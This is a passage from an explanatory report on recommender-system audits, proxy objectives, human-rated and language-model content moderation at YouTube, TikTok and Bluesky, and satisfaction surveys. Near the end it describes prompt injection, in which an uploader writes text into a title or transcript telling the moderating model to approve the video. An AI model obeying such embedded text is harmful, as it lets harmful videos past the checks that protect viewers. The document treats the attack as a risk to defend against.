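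### Changing the recommendations on an imitation site

The methods described so far measure what people watch or what is suggested to them, but the worry is about how this affects them. Liu and colleagues could test those effects because they could change the recommendations on their imitation of YouTube. In three of the four experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people got two suggestions that agreed with it and two that didn't, while others got three that agreed and one that didn't.

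The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals chose a mix of videos that was 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives chose one that was 12 points less liberal. In one experiment, conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. In most other comparisons, the effect on opinions was indistinguishable from zero.

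The choice of the first video shifted moderates' opinions on gun control, so 23 minutes of viewing could change some opinions. But moving from two agreeing suggestions to three is a fairly small change. For the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues therefore assigned people to watch sequences of minimum-wage videos that grew steadily more extreme, without letting them choose any of the videos. Even this produced little change in attitudes.

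The experimenters also checked the suggestions they had collected from the real YouTube. Extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones, which agrees with the results from the bots that replayed real histories and roughly with those from the 100,000 test profiles. Three quite different methods thus found that YouTube's recommendations did not become steadily more extreme after 2019, or did so only very slightly. But the experiments used two ordinary policy topics. People worry most about viewers becoming white nationalists or vaccine refusers, and it would be unethical to try to cause that in volunteers.

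### Videos that people regret

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, let viewers decide what counted as a bad video. For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed an extension with a button for reporting videos they wished they hadn't watched. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports. The most common subjects included misinformation, violence and hate speech.

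Mozilla's best-known result is that 71 percent of the reports concerned recommended videos. But if about 70 percent of YouTube viewing comes from recommendations, as the company has said, a similar share of regrets would come from them even if recommended videos were no worse than any others. The rate of regret is a better comparison. It was 13.9 per 10,000 recommended videos and 9.6 per 10,000 videos that people had searched for. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because people who search have chosen the subject.

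Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that 12 percent of the videos broke YouTube's rules or shouldn't have been recommended under them. The other 88 percent were videos that someone regretted watching but YouTube's rules allowed. The figures depend on reports from volunteers who had signed up to look for bad recommendations.

Mozilla also compared regretted recommendations with what the person had just been watching. Where the record allowed a comparison, 43 percent were unrelated. One volunteer went from an Art Garfunkel music video to a video claiming to expose a debate moderator's ties to the Democrats. This is some evidence against the view that the recommender only gives people what they already want. But the record covered at most the last five pages, so YouTube may have been responding to something the volunteer watched a month earlier.

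The rate of regret was 60 percent higher in countries where English isn't the main language. YouTube had introduced its 2019 changes first in the United States and other English-speaking countries, so the difference could be a sign that the changes worked. Mozilla points out that cultural differences in reporting could also explain it.

### Accounts that look for anger

For *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, Habib and Nithyanand (2025) used 560 signed-in test accounts. Each account selected, from the 20 Up Next suggestions, the video whose transcript scored highest for its assigned preference, and repeated this 100 times. Some accounts were assigned words that express anger, and others positive language. As a check, some were assigned transcripts with an unusual number of the letter "h". A control group selected videos at random. The table shows how much higher the suggestions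 scored on each preference for accounts assigned that preference than for the control group.

| Account looked for | Started from news | Fitness | Gaming | Random videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +138% | +271% | +116% | +90% |
| Positive language | +49% | +41% | +4% | +46% |
| The letter "h" | +32% | +27% | +25% | +20% |

Accounts that chose angry videos got many more angry suggestions. Accounts that chose positive videos also got more of them, except in gaming, so the paper's title describes only part of the findings. Most of the increases for the letter "h" were not statistically significant.

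Habib and Nithyanand expected YouTube to recommend angry videos by learning each account's taste. To test this, they requested suggestions for the same videos without signing in, so that YouTube had no history to use. The personalised suggestions scored 6 to 9 percent lower for anger than these, even though the signed-in history was full of angry videos. Most of the effect must therefore come from what YouTube places beside an angry video for any viewer. Those suggestions probably reflect what previous viewers of the video watched next, though the researchers couldn't see this directly. The anger scores are also crude because they rely on word counts, and a calm report about a riot contains many of the same words as a rant.

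### Eating disorders and body image

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, has run the same kind of test twice for teenagers with eating disorders. For *YouTube’s Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, ran 100 searches about eating disorders and recorded the first ten Up Next suggestions each time. CBS News reported that they classed 344 of the 1,000 suggestions as harmful, and 638 as being about eating disorders or weight loss.

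The group published a follow-up called *Up Next* in July 2026. CCDH's campaign page *What I Wish I'd Never Seen* reports that the share of harmful suggestions had fallen to one in nine. Citi Newsroom described the British part of the test, in which the researchers watched ten videos about dieting and body image and examined the next 100 suggestions. One in ten was harmful, compared with one in four in 2024. The 100 suggestions were not independent, because they all followed from the same ten videos, but similar results from American and EU profiles make it unlikely that the fall was due to chance.

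MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026) reported that CCDH sees the improvement as a sign that regulation works, since Britain and the EU began enforcing new online safety laws between the two tests. That is plausible, but YouTube was already lowering the ranking of some eating-disorder videos at the time of the first test, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there's more work to do* (2026), and the rate also fell in the United States. With only two measurements and no comparison group, nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the laws.

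By December 2026 the group had renamed itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm and run a test on TikTok. It created six accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, which paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building, and examined 6,781 posts, according to Hamza Faisal (2026) of the news site Paktechstan. The researchers judged that by the second hour one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, according to the group's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*. Once the accounts behaved as if their body anxiety was getting worse, they received 19 times as many posts about suicide and self-harm. That may still be a small number if they received few such posts at first, but TikTok was recommending self-harm posts to accounts that had shown an interest in muscles.

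Campaigners run these tests and decide for themselves which videos are harmful. They start from accounts already used to view risky material, so the results don't estimate how much of it an average teenager sees. The tests describe what happens to teenagers who go looking for such material, which is the relevant group for eating disorders.

### Push or demand

Evidence from 2019 onwards mostly favours the view that YouTube serves an existing demand for extremist political videos. The audience for extremist channels is small, and subscribers account for most of the views. On average, people who watch far-right channels choose more partisan videos than the recommender would play for them. Data from this period give little support to the idea that YouTube radicalises large numbers of ordinary viewers. The idea remains unproven for the years before 2019, and the main study of those years points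 against it.

Some evidence still supports a narrower version of the other view. The 100,000 test profiles encountered conspiracy channels they had never watched, and Mozilla's volunteers regretted videos unrelated to the last few they had seen. A recommender can also strengthen a demand it didn't create. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak tested this in their 2026 paper, *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, using 18 groups of 1,000 test accounts. Harmful videos made up none, a quarter or half of the accounts' starting history. In each of 30 rounds, the accounts picked a video and received new suggestions. In one comparison, the harmful share of suggestions rose by 0.6 percentage points when accounts chose from YouTube's own list, and fell by 0.9 points when the researchers first moved harmful videos to the bottom.

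YouTube's algorithm was the same in both cases, and only the order in which the accounts saw its suggestions differed. The feed followed what the accounts picked, which supports the demand view. But their picks depended on the order of the list, which YouTube sets outside the laboratory, so the result also weakens that view as a defence. The effects were small and appeared mainly on the homepage.

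The two views barely conflict on body image. A girl who searches for extreme diets already wants such videos, and the recommender harms her by supplying them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the demand comes from her impulsive self, and her search doesn't excuse the platform for continuing to recommend more.

### Why an audit can't identify the objective

These audits don't establish whether ranking by engagement causes harmful recommendations, because an audit records which videos a system recommended, and different objectives can produce the same list. Haroon and colleagues write that recommendation systems on social media are designed solely to optimise engagement, and Habib and Nithyanand blame the pursuit of watch time, but neither team's data test these claims.

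The next table scores the four videos in the running example in three ways. The first is expected watch time per impression. The second counts only minutes from viewers who would give the video four or five stars, assuming they watch for as long as everyone else. The third is expected watch time again, but the conspiracy documentary's score is halved because the platform has recognised it as borderline.

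| Video | Watch time | Watch time from satisfied viewers | Watch time, with C's score halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Long conspiracy documentary | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| D. Tutorial | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| B. Real match highlights | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| A. Match highlights, falsely labelled | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The order is C, D, B, A every time. An auditor who finds the documentary at the top can't tell whether the platform ranks only by minutes watched, asks viewers what they think of videos, or already demotes this one but too little to change the order. These would call for different remedies. The documentary might also be first because candidate generation found nothing better, and the auditor never sees the videos it left out.

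A fall in harmful recommendations is also hard to interpret. When they drop from one in three to one in nine, YouTube may have changed what its ranker predicts, or it may have trained a classifier to catch eating-disorder videos and left the ranker's objective unchanged. The second fix would not work on the next harmful trend until someone built a classifier for that too.

Finding out which part of an objective is responsible requires changing that part and keeping everything else the same. Researchers have come closer to this on X, where they compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted to see. On YouTube only the company can do it, and it constantly runs such experiments on live viewers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their systems every year, which could have made some of the results public. *Measuring Risk II* (2026), a report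 from KGI, a Georgetown University institute, compared YouTube's assessment with what American lawsuits have revealed, and concluded that the assessment does not turn the company's internal capacity into findings that regulators or the public can use.

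## Why "legitimate and harmless" cannot be written as code

A platform could keep ranking by engagement but recommend only videos that are legitimate and harmless. This condition would take one line of code if a function could classify every video correctly, but that function is difficult to write.

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a system's goal at three levels. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is what the designer writes down, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does in use. The robot in this table is their example.

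| Level | Robot that moves a mug | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Move the mug in good time and break nothing | Recommend videos that benefit the viewer and hurt nobody |
| Design | A formula with penalties for slowness, wrong placement and getting too close to objects | Expected watch time per impression |
| Revealed | What the robot does with the mug | The conspiracy documentary comes first |

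Machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks with a good proxy. For example, engineers training a system to recognise objects in photographs can count its mistakes on photographs that people have labelled. Rudner and Toner use YouTube and Facebook as examples of tasks without one. They assume the ideal there would be to maximise engagement without radicalising anyone. This ideal is modest, since it would still allow any number of useless videos.

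They add that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm, because its designer may not care about the harm. A bad feed therefore doesn't prove that a company failed to write down what it wanted.

### Why no rule captures harm

A computer receives a video as numbers. Ten minutes of high-definition footage contains 18,000 frames of about six million numbers each, plus the sound. A programmer can write an exact test for whether a video lasts more than ten minutes, or whether its title contains the word "cure". The second test would flag a video promoting a fake cancer cure, but also a guide called "How to cure ham" and a doctor's lecture on why the fake cure doesn't work. It would miss a video called "The drink that melts tumours". The programmer could add exceptions for ham and for doctors, but would then need more exceptions for people who pretend to be doctors.

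Platforms' written policies are long partly for this reason. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Even the longest is written in ordinary language, which someone has to interpret for each post.

The same footage can also be acceptable in one video and dangerous in another. Film of a bombing might appear in a news report, a history lecture or a recruitment video for the group that planted the bomb. YouTube tells its reviewers to protect videos with a clear educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose, but a reviewer has to infer that purpose from the narration, the editing and the uploader, because the footage alone doesn't show it. The same problem arises with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use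 among themselves but which are insults from outsiders. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines how AI systems moderate these words. A rule that doesn't account for the speaker must either suppress the group's own speech or let the insult through.

People also disagree about what is harmful. Goodrow, writing for YouTube in 2021, gave this as a reason for leaving borderline videos up. He wrote that misinformation, unlike terrorism or child safety, "often lacks a clear consensus", and that people with different backgrounds can see it differently. A shared policy reduces this disagreement but doesn't end it. When Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky's own labels to review 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged, they judged 83.7 percent unsafe and so disagreed with about one in six of the flags.

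Some harm comes from a sequence of videos. One video about losing weight may not harm a 13-year-old, but fifty in an evening might. A function that takes one video as its input gives the same answer for the first and the fiftieth. A platform could limit how many dieting videos it shows in an hour, but someone would have to decide which subjects need a limit, and for which viewers.

Some videos also harm people who aren't watching them, such as the shop worker in a prank video. In 2016, YouTube began predicting whether videos showed minors in risky situations, and it stopped recommending those that probably did. Viewers' clicks, watch time and ratings don't show what happens to a child in the video.

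Finally, creators adapt to any rule that reduces their views. If the platform demotes titles with "cure", they can write "heal". *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and mentions uploaders who use split-screen effects to hide violations from automatic checks. The system examines only a sample of each video's frames, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a prohibited image in a single frame. If a system checked 12 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute clip, an image shown for half a second would have only a 10 percent chance of being sampled.

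ByteDance keeps its code, model and training data secret so that people can't use them to evade the system. This secrecy also makes it harder for an honest creator to find out why a video failed.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, an objective that covers most of what people care about is not good enough.

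In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, *s* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*L*</sub>), one for each attribute people care about. Overall utility, *U*(*s*), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value, *b*<sub>*i*</sub>. The designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

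Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. This limit represents viewers' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is harder but possible, so the designers include both in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being. The feed starts out diverse and good for the community. The table shows what happens with invented starting values.

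| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every stage, so an engineer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress, but utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below its starting point. At first the feed has very little revenue or engagement, so it is worth giving up some diversity to get more. After the midpoint the trade is bad, but the machine keeps making it because diversity doesn't count towards the proxy.

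The general theorem allows much larger losses. Take any level of utility *u*, however low. A machine that fully optimises a fixed, incomplete proxy will end up at *u* or below if two conditions hold:

- For every value of *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if the machine pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because each extra unit of an attribute then adds less utility for the resources it takes.
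- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on *u* and on the proxy.

When these conditions hold, it doesn't matter which attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing, or which optimisation method the machine uses. If compactness fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a machine can optimise fully without this guaranteed loss. (The recommender in the table loses only a little because squaring makes a negative value use up resources too, so the machine has no reason to push diversity below zero. The theorem assumes that giving up more of one attribute always leaves room for more of another.)

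A video feed meets some of these assumptions better than others. Videos do compete for a limited resource, since each place in the feed can go to only one of them. But platforms revise their objectives, whereas the machine in the theorem keeps the same proxy forever. Platforms also delete the worst videos, which in the model's terms raises the minimum for some omitted attributes and limits the loss. And an omitted attribute can improve along with the proxy for a while, as honest labelling did when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time. The theorem is a good reason to worry more about omissions as optimisation gets stronger, but it doesn't measure how bad a particular feed is.

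One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the machine to change any attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, but the machine would have to hold constant a long list of things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. At each stage, people include the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and the machine makes a small improvement before they revise the proxy again. This is sure to help only if the machine never reduces an omitted attribute without improving the proxy, and if it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. Without the first condition, the safest choice in the model is to switch the machine off at once.

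YouTube's move from clicks to watch time, and later to surveys, resembles this second remedy. But the people in the model can see the state of every attribute, including those outside the proxy. The designers of the imaginary recommender left out community well-being because it was hard to measure, and the same difficulty would make it hard to notice when to add it.

### Learning the judgement from people

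YouTube doesn't try to define harm in a formula. It has people judge some videos and trains a model to predict what they would say about the rest. Its reason is that engagement and surveys work well for music and entertainment but not for facts, since someone can be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, a blog post from December 2019, and Goodrow's later account describe the steps:

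1. YouTube publishes guidelines for rating videos and trains evaluators in many countries to apply them.
2. Up to nine evaluators assess each video in the sample. Doctors advise on videos about specific medical treatments.
3. YouTube combines their answers into scores. One estimates how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation, and another measures how authoritative it is.
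4. Engineers train classifiers to predict these judgements and run them on videos across the site.
5. The recommender demotes borderline videos. For news and information, it also promotes authoritative ones.

Evaluators decide whether a video is borderline by considering whether it is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. To judge how authoritative it is, they ask what expertise the subject requires, what reputation the speaker and channel have, and whether the video is satire. They also ask whether it delivers on its promise, which ranking by clicks does not measure.

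The design specification is now roughly "videos that trained evaluators would not call borderline". This is far better than a list of forbidden words, because people can recognise satire or a lecture that debunks a fake cure. But the evaluators' judgments still depend on who wrote their guidelines, and nine opinions are combined into a single number even if the evaluators split five to four. Because they rate individual videos or channels, their scores also don't capture the harm from fifty dieting videos in a row.

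In 2011 YouTube built classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations, and in 2015 it began to demote sensational tabloid material. YouTube said its 2019 changes would demote borderline videos, such as those promoting phony miracle cures or making blatantly false claims about the 9/11 attacks. It said the changes would affect less than one percent of the content on the site and that the demoted videos would stay available.

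YouTube later reported that watch time for borderline videos had fallen 70 percent. This figure compares a 28-day average from September and October 2019 with the level in January, when the changes began. It covers only US viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. Someone who already subscribed to a conspiracy channel could have watched as much as before, so the figure doesn't measure the change in total viewing of borderline content. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the changes well beyond the United States.

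Goodrow also reports that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months, compared with having no limits. That is a large gain for a live test. It suggests that removing low-quality videos doesn't always reduce a platform's viewing time, even if those videos attract many clicks. But the figure is for tabloid material and may not hold for a 22-minute conspiracy documentary that most of its viewers enjoy.

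All these figures are the company's own, and outsiders can't check them. YouTube doesn't explain in its posts how it identified borderline videos when it calculated the 70 percent. If it relied on its own classifiers, the calculation left out any videos that the classifiers missed. Goodrow also wrote that borderline videos are not, on average, more engaging than others, and that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. Both claims may be true, but a recommender chooses videos for one person at a time, and a video that most people dislike can still have the highest predicted watch time for someone who believes its claims.

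### How demotion changes the ranking

YouTube hasn't published the formula it uses for demotion. A simple version multiplies a video's score by the estimated probability that it is *not* borderline:

adjusted score = expected watch time × (1 − *p*)

Suppose that the classifier gives the conspiracy documentary a *p* of 0.9 and the other three videos a *p* of zero.

| Video | Expected watch time | 1 − *p* | Adjusted score |
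|---|---|---|---|
| D. Tutorial | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| B. Real match highlights | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| C. Long conspiracy documentary | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| A. Match highlights, falsely labelled | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The documentary drops from first place to third. This happens only if the classifier is fairly confident. C falls behind the tutorial only if *p* is above 0.51, and behind the real highlights only if *p* is above 0.56.

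The documentary's creator can now gain views by lowering the classifier's estimate. If a calmer narrator and a few shots of a laboratory bring it down from 0.9 to 0.4, the documentary's score rises from 0.11 to 0.66 and it returns to first place, even though its false claims and watch time haven't changed.

### Why accurate classifiers make many wrong flags

Borderline videos are rare, which makes them hard to find without also flagging many acceptable ones. If 0.5 percent of a million videos are borderline, a classifier that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 4,500 borderline videos and 9,950 acceptable ones.

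| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Acceptable | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 14,450 flagged videos, 4,500 are borderline, so only about 31 percent of the flags are right. To raise that to 90 percent while catching just as many borderline videos, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 500 acceptable ones. That is 0.05 percent of all acceptable videos, a twentieth of the original error rate.

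This is one reason to demote videos instead of deleting them. If the platform wrongly demotes a video, the creator loses part of the audience, but the video stays up and subscribers can still find it. The platform can also demote in proportion to *p*, so a doubtful case loses less of its audience than a clear one. But the creators of those 9,950 videos may never learn why their views fell.

### Language models as judges of video

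Until recently, a platform needed a separate classifier for each kind of harm and had to retrain whenever its policy changed. A language model that can process images can instead apply a policy written in plain words. Nobody has to turn the policy into a formula, so the objection that no formula over pixels defines harm is much weaker. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that this works well enough for platforms to use.

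*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. They turned the policies into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video features alcohol. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of target videos that are found). The best models scored 0.91 and the reviewers scored 0.98. One of those models cost $28 for the whole set, compared with $974 for the reviewers.

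Some of the mistakes were the kind a word list would make. All six models classed a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related, and two did the same with a lawn-care company's video called "grass dealer".

More than half of the videos in that test belonged to the categories the models were meant to detect, so precision was higher than it would be on ordinary uploads. The $28 model wrongly flagged about one in six of the safe videos. If it did the same on the million videos above, fewer than 3 percent of its flags would be correct. Ordinary uploads are probably easier to recognise as safe than the safe videos in this test, so the true figure should be higher, but an F1 score of 0.91 on a balanced set is still weak evidence of how well a model would perform on a whole platform.

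Majumdar and colleagues measured this difference using posts with text and images, not video. They gave several language models Bluesky's written policy and tested them on different sets of 1,000 posts. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, the best model had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.97. On randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7 percent were unsafe, its precision was 0.55 and its recall was 0.67. It found about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others, so nearly half its flags were wrong. Bluesky's own system made no wrong flags in the random set but found only about three of the unsafe posts.

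### Use at full scale

Cost used to be a strong argument against having a language model check every upload. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok reduced it. A cheap first stage compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones, and a language model judges only the 2.5 percent that look risky. This costs 1.5 percent as much as running the language model on every video.

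The language model reached an F1 score of 0.61 on videos that passed the first stage, compared with 0.37 for a conventional classifier. In live use, automatic moderation actions rose by 41 percent and precision improved. But the language model can't catch what the first stage discards, which may include new kinds of harm that don't resemble anything in the bank.

By 2026, ByteDance had replaced more than 1,000 policy classifiers with one model that writes a short description of each video, focusing on possible violations. Yang and colleagues put the cost at about $180 per million videos, against more than $3,000 for commercial models. For a platform with 200 million uploads a day, that is $36,000 a day instead of more than $600,000. In a simulation, the share of views that went to missed violations fell from 0.255 to 0.146 percent. The rate of "overkill", or action against acceptable videos,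 fell from 35.4 to 22.3 percent. The company can also use fewer than 50 examples to train a detector for a new dangerous trend, such as challenges that involve pouring hot water.

These models can also handle some problems their developers didn't anticipate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model for short videos that learned from annotation guidelines and then performed well on kinds of violation absent from this stage of training.

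### Context outside the video

*HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models understand why a video is harmful. Each model answered three multiple-choice questions about each of 1,379 harmful videos. One question was about something visible or audible in the clip, one about the clip's overall message, and one about a harm that takes outside knowledge to recognise, such as a gesture that is hateful only in a particular community.

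| | Visible or audible evidence | Message of the clip | Context outside the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 19 models | 96.0% | 84.6% | 65.8% |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Random guessing | 24.9% | 24.9% | 25.1% |

The models were almost as good as people at noticing what was in the video, but much worse when its meaning depended on history or culture. The gap was especially wide for Chinese videos. The bombing footage presents the same problem, because the pictures alone aren't enough to judge it. The people in the comparison were trained annotators who knew the benchmark's policy, so ordinary viewers might score lower.

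The gap can be narrowed. Wu and colleagues raised a small model's score on outside context from 48.1 to 70.1 percent by training it to recognise when it needed more information and letting it look up related examples. *Beyond the Explicit* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several open models detected implicit harm better when they looked first for surface evidence and then for what it implied. Newer models will probably do better. But Wu and colleagues tested only harmful videos, so a model that labelled every video harmful would lose no points. Including harmless videos about harmful subjects, such as a documentary about hate speech, would make the test harder.

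### Whose policy, and how strict

Someone would still have to write the policy, even if a model could apply it perfectly. In Rudner and Toner's terms, a policy in plain words is another design specification, though much closer to what people mean than a formula for watch time. Wu and colleagues say their own labels contain value judgements and are not "a universal moral ontology".

The wording of a policy also affects which posts a model flags. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to the bare labels roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged. Given the same policy, one model tended to call a post rude and cite the definition of rudeness, while another cleared similar posts and cited an exception. Each of the two models never cited about half of the rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even a minor change in wording can alter the decision on an unchanged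 post. It proposes storing past decisions instead and judging each new post by a vote among sufficiently similar cases, so that the platform changes its policy by relabelling cases. This avoids sensitivity to wording, but people still have to decide the original cases.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a platform's policy may not be the highest authority, because the company that built the model gives it instructions that take priority. ByteDance ran into a version of this problem when commercial models refused to describe some of the violent and sexual videos it needed to check. Neumann and colleagues also argue that people need a way to contest a decision and someone who is responsible for it. A model can't take responsibility, so they would let it assist human moderators but not replace them. People could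 review only a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of daily uploads, so a platform would have to choose which decisions to send them.

A better model doesn't settle how cautious the platform should be either. Let *H* be the harm from recommending a harmful video and *F* the loss from demoting an acceptable one. If *p* is the probability that a video is harmful, demoting it makes sense when

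*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the platform should demote videos with a *p* above 0.5. If recommending a harmful video is nine times as bad as demoting an acceptable one, the threshold drops to 0.1 and many more acceptable videos lose viewers. The ratio might reasonably be higher for a fake cancer cure than for a silly theory about the moon landing. A more accurate model gives a better estimate of *p*, but somebody still has to choose *H* and *F*. The creator, the viewer and the platform have different interests in that choice.

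Language models also give creators new ways to game the system. The ByteDance model that makes moderation decisions receives the title, the uploader's nickname and profile, the text on the screen and a transcript of the speech, all of which the uploader can write. An uploader could include a sentence telling the model to approve the video, a technique called prompt injection. Yang and colleagues don't report such attacks on their system, but Neumann and colleagues list prompt injection among the known ways around AI moderation. Language models help the platform respond, because changing a few words in a policy is much faster than retraining a thousand classifiers. But creators can also use them to test versions of a script until one gets through.

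Even a perfect filter for harm would leave most of the ranking unchanged. The tutorial and both match videos are harmless, so the platform would still have to rank them. If it uses watch time, the weaknesses of that measure remain. A language model could score the videos for depth or usefulness instead, but that would replace the platform's objective rather than just add a condition to it.

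## Ranking by satisfaction surveys and weighted signals

YouTube responded to the weaknesses of watch time by asking viewers what they thought of the videos. Its measure, *valued watch time*, counts only the time people spend on videos that they rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube described the procedure in 2021:

1. Some viewers receive a survey about a video they have watched and rate it from one to five stars.
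2. People who give a high or low rating then say why. A good video might have been inspirational or meaningful, for instance.
3. The time counts as valued if the rating is four or five. Otherwise it counts as nothing.
4. Most people never answer, so engineers train a model on the ratings to predict what everyone else would have said.
5. They leave some of the ratings out of the training data and check the predictions against them.

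YouTube product manager Rachel Alves put the number of surveys at "millions" a month, in a video quoted in vidIQ's *youtube algorithm loves these video metrics*.

For the four videos in the running example, the calculation per impression is

valued watch time = click probability × minutes watched × share of viewers giving 4 or 5 stars

As in the earlier comparison, the conspiracy documentary (C) comes first with 0.66, followed by the tutorial (D) with 0.49, the real highlights (B) with 0.34 and the falsely labelled highlights (A) with 0.01.

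Ranking by watch time alone lets a creator raise a video's rank by making a deception last longer. With the survey, this works only if viewers don't resent the deception afterwards. A's creator could still keep people waiting three minutes for footage that never comes, but if only one viewer in ten is satisfied, A's valued watch time would be 0.06 and it would stay in last place.

C still ranks first. Even if every viewer gave the tutorial five stars, it would score only 0.54. C would fall behind the tutorial only if its satisfied share dropped from 60 percent to below about 44 percent. YouTube's flat-Earth example illustrates the same point, and the company relies on demoting such videos.

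In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that YouTube also had an internal measure called "quality watch time", which it hoped would identify viewing that did more than hold people's attention. The name suggests that the measure assessed the video as well as the viewer's reaction. Bloomberg gave no formula, so it is unclear how much the measure differed from valued watch time.

### Who answers, and when

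Kuaishou asks some viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain with one tap while the video keeps playing. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the company shows the questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of views, because it interrupts people, and that fewer than 2 percent respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

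The questionnaire appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so respondents have seen enough to judge. Anyone who swipes away sooner is never asked. Li and colleagues also want to measure the viewer's immediate experience, not their longer-term interests or values. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self may be answering. Someone watching at one in the morning could truthfully tap "satisfied" on every clip and regret the whole session the next day.

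A survey at Google asks people to rate an item sampled from their recent history, so a little more time passes before they rate it. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the response rate at around 2 percent, which gives roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. They also examined more than two million rated interactions to see whether the answers added information beyond what behaviour showed. People who gave higher ratings had typically completed more of the item, but completion varied widely among people who gave the same rating, and people who had completed the same fraction often gave quite different ratings.

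Li and colleagues checked their questionnaire by comparing the answers with behaviour. People who answered "satisfied" had engaged with that video more than they usually did, and people who answered "dissatisfied" had engaged less. The team takes this as evidence that the answers are valid. It is some evidence, but the questionnaire would be unnecessary if its answers matched behaviour perfectly.

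The people who respond are also unrepresentative. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Traverse, Potter and colleagues, 2020) found that response rates and ratings rise together. In an invented example, a platform surveys 10,000 frequent users, of whom 80 percent are satisfied, and 10,000 occasional users, of whom 40 percent are, so the true average is 60 percent. If 400 of the frequent users answer but only 100 of the occasional ones do, 72 percent of the answers are favourable.

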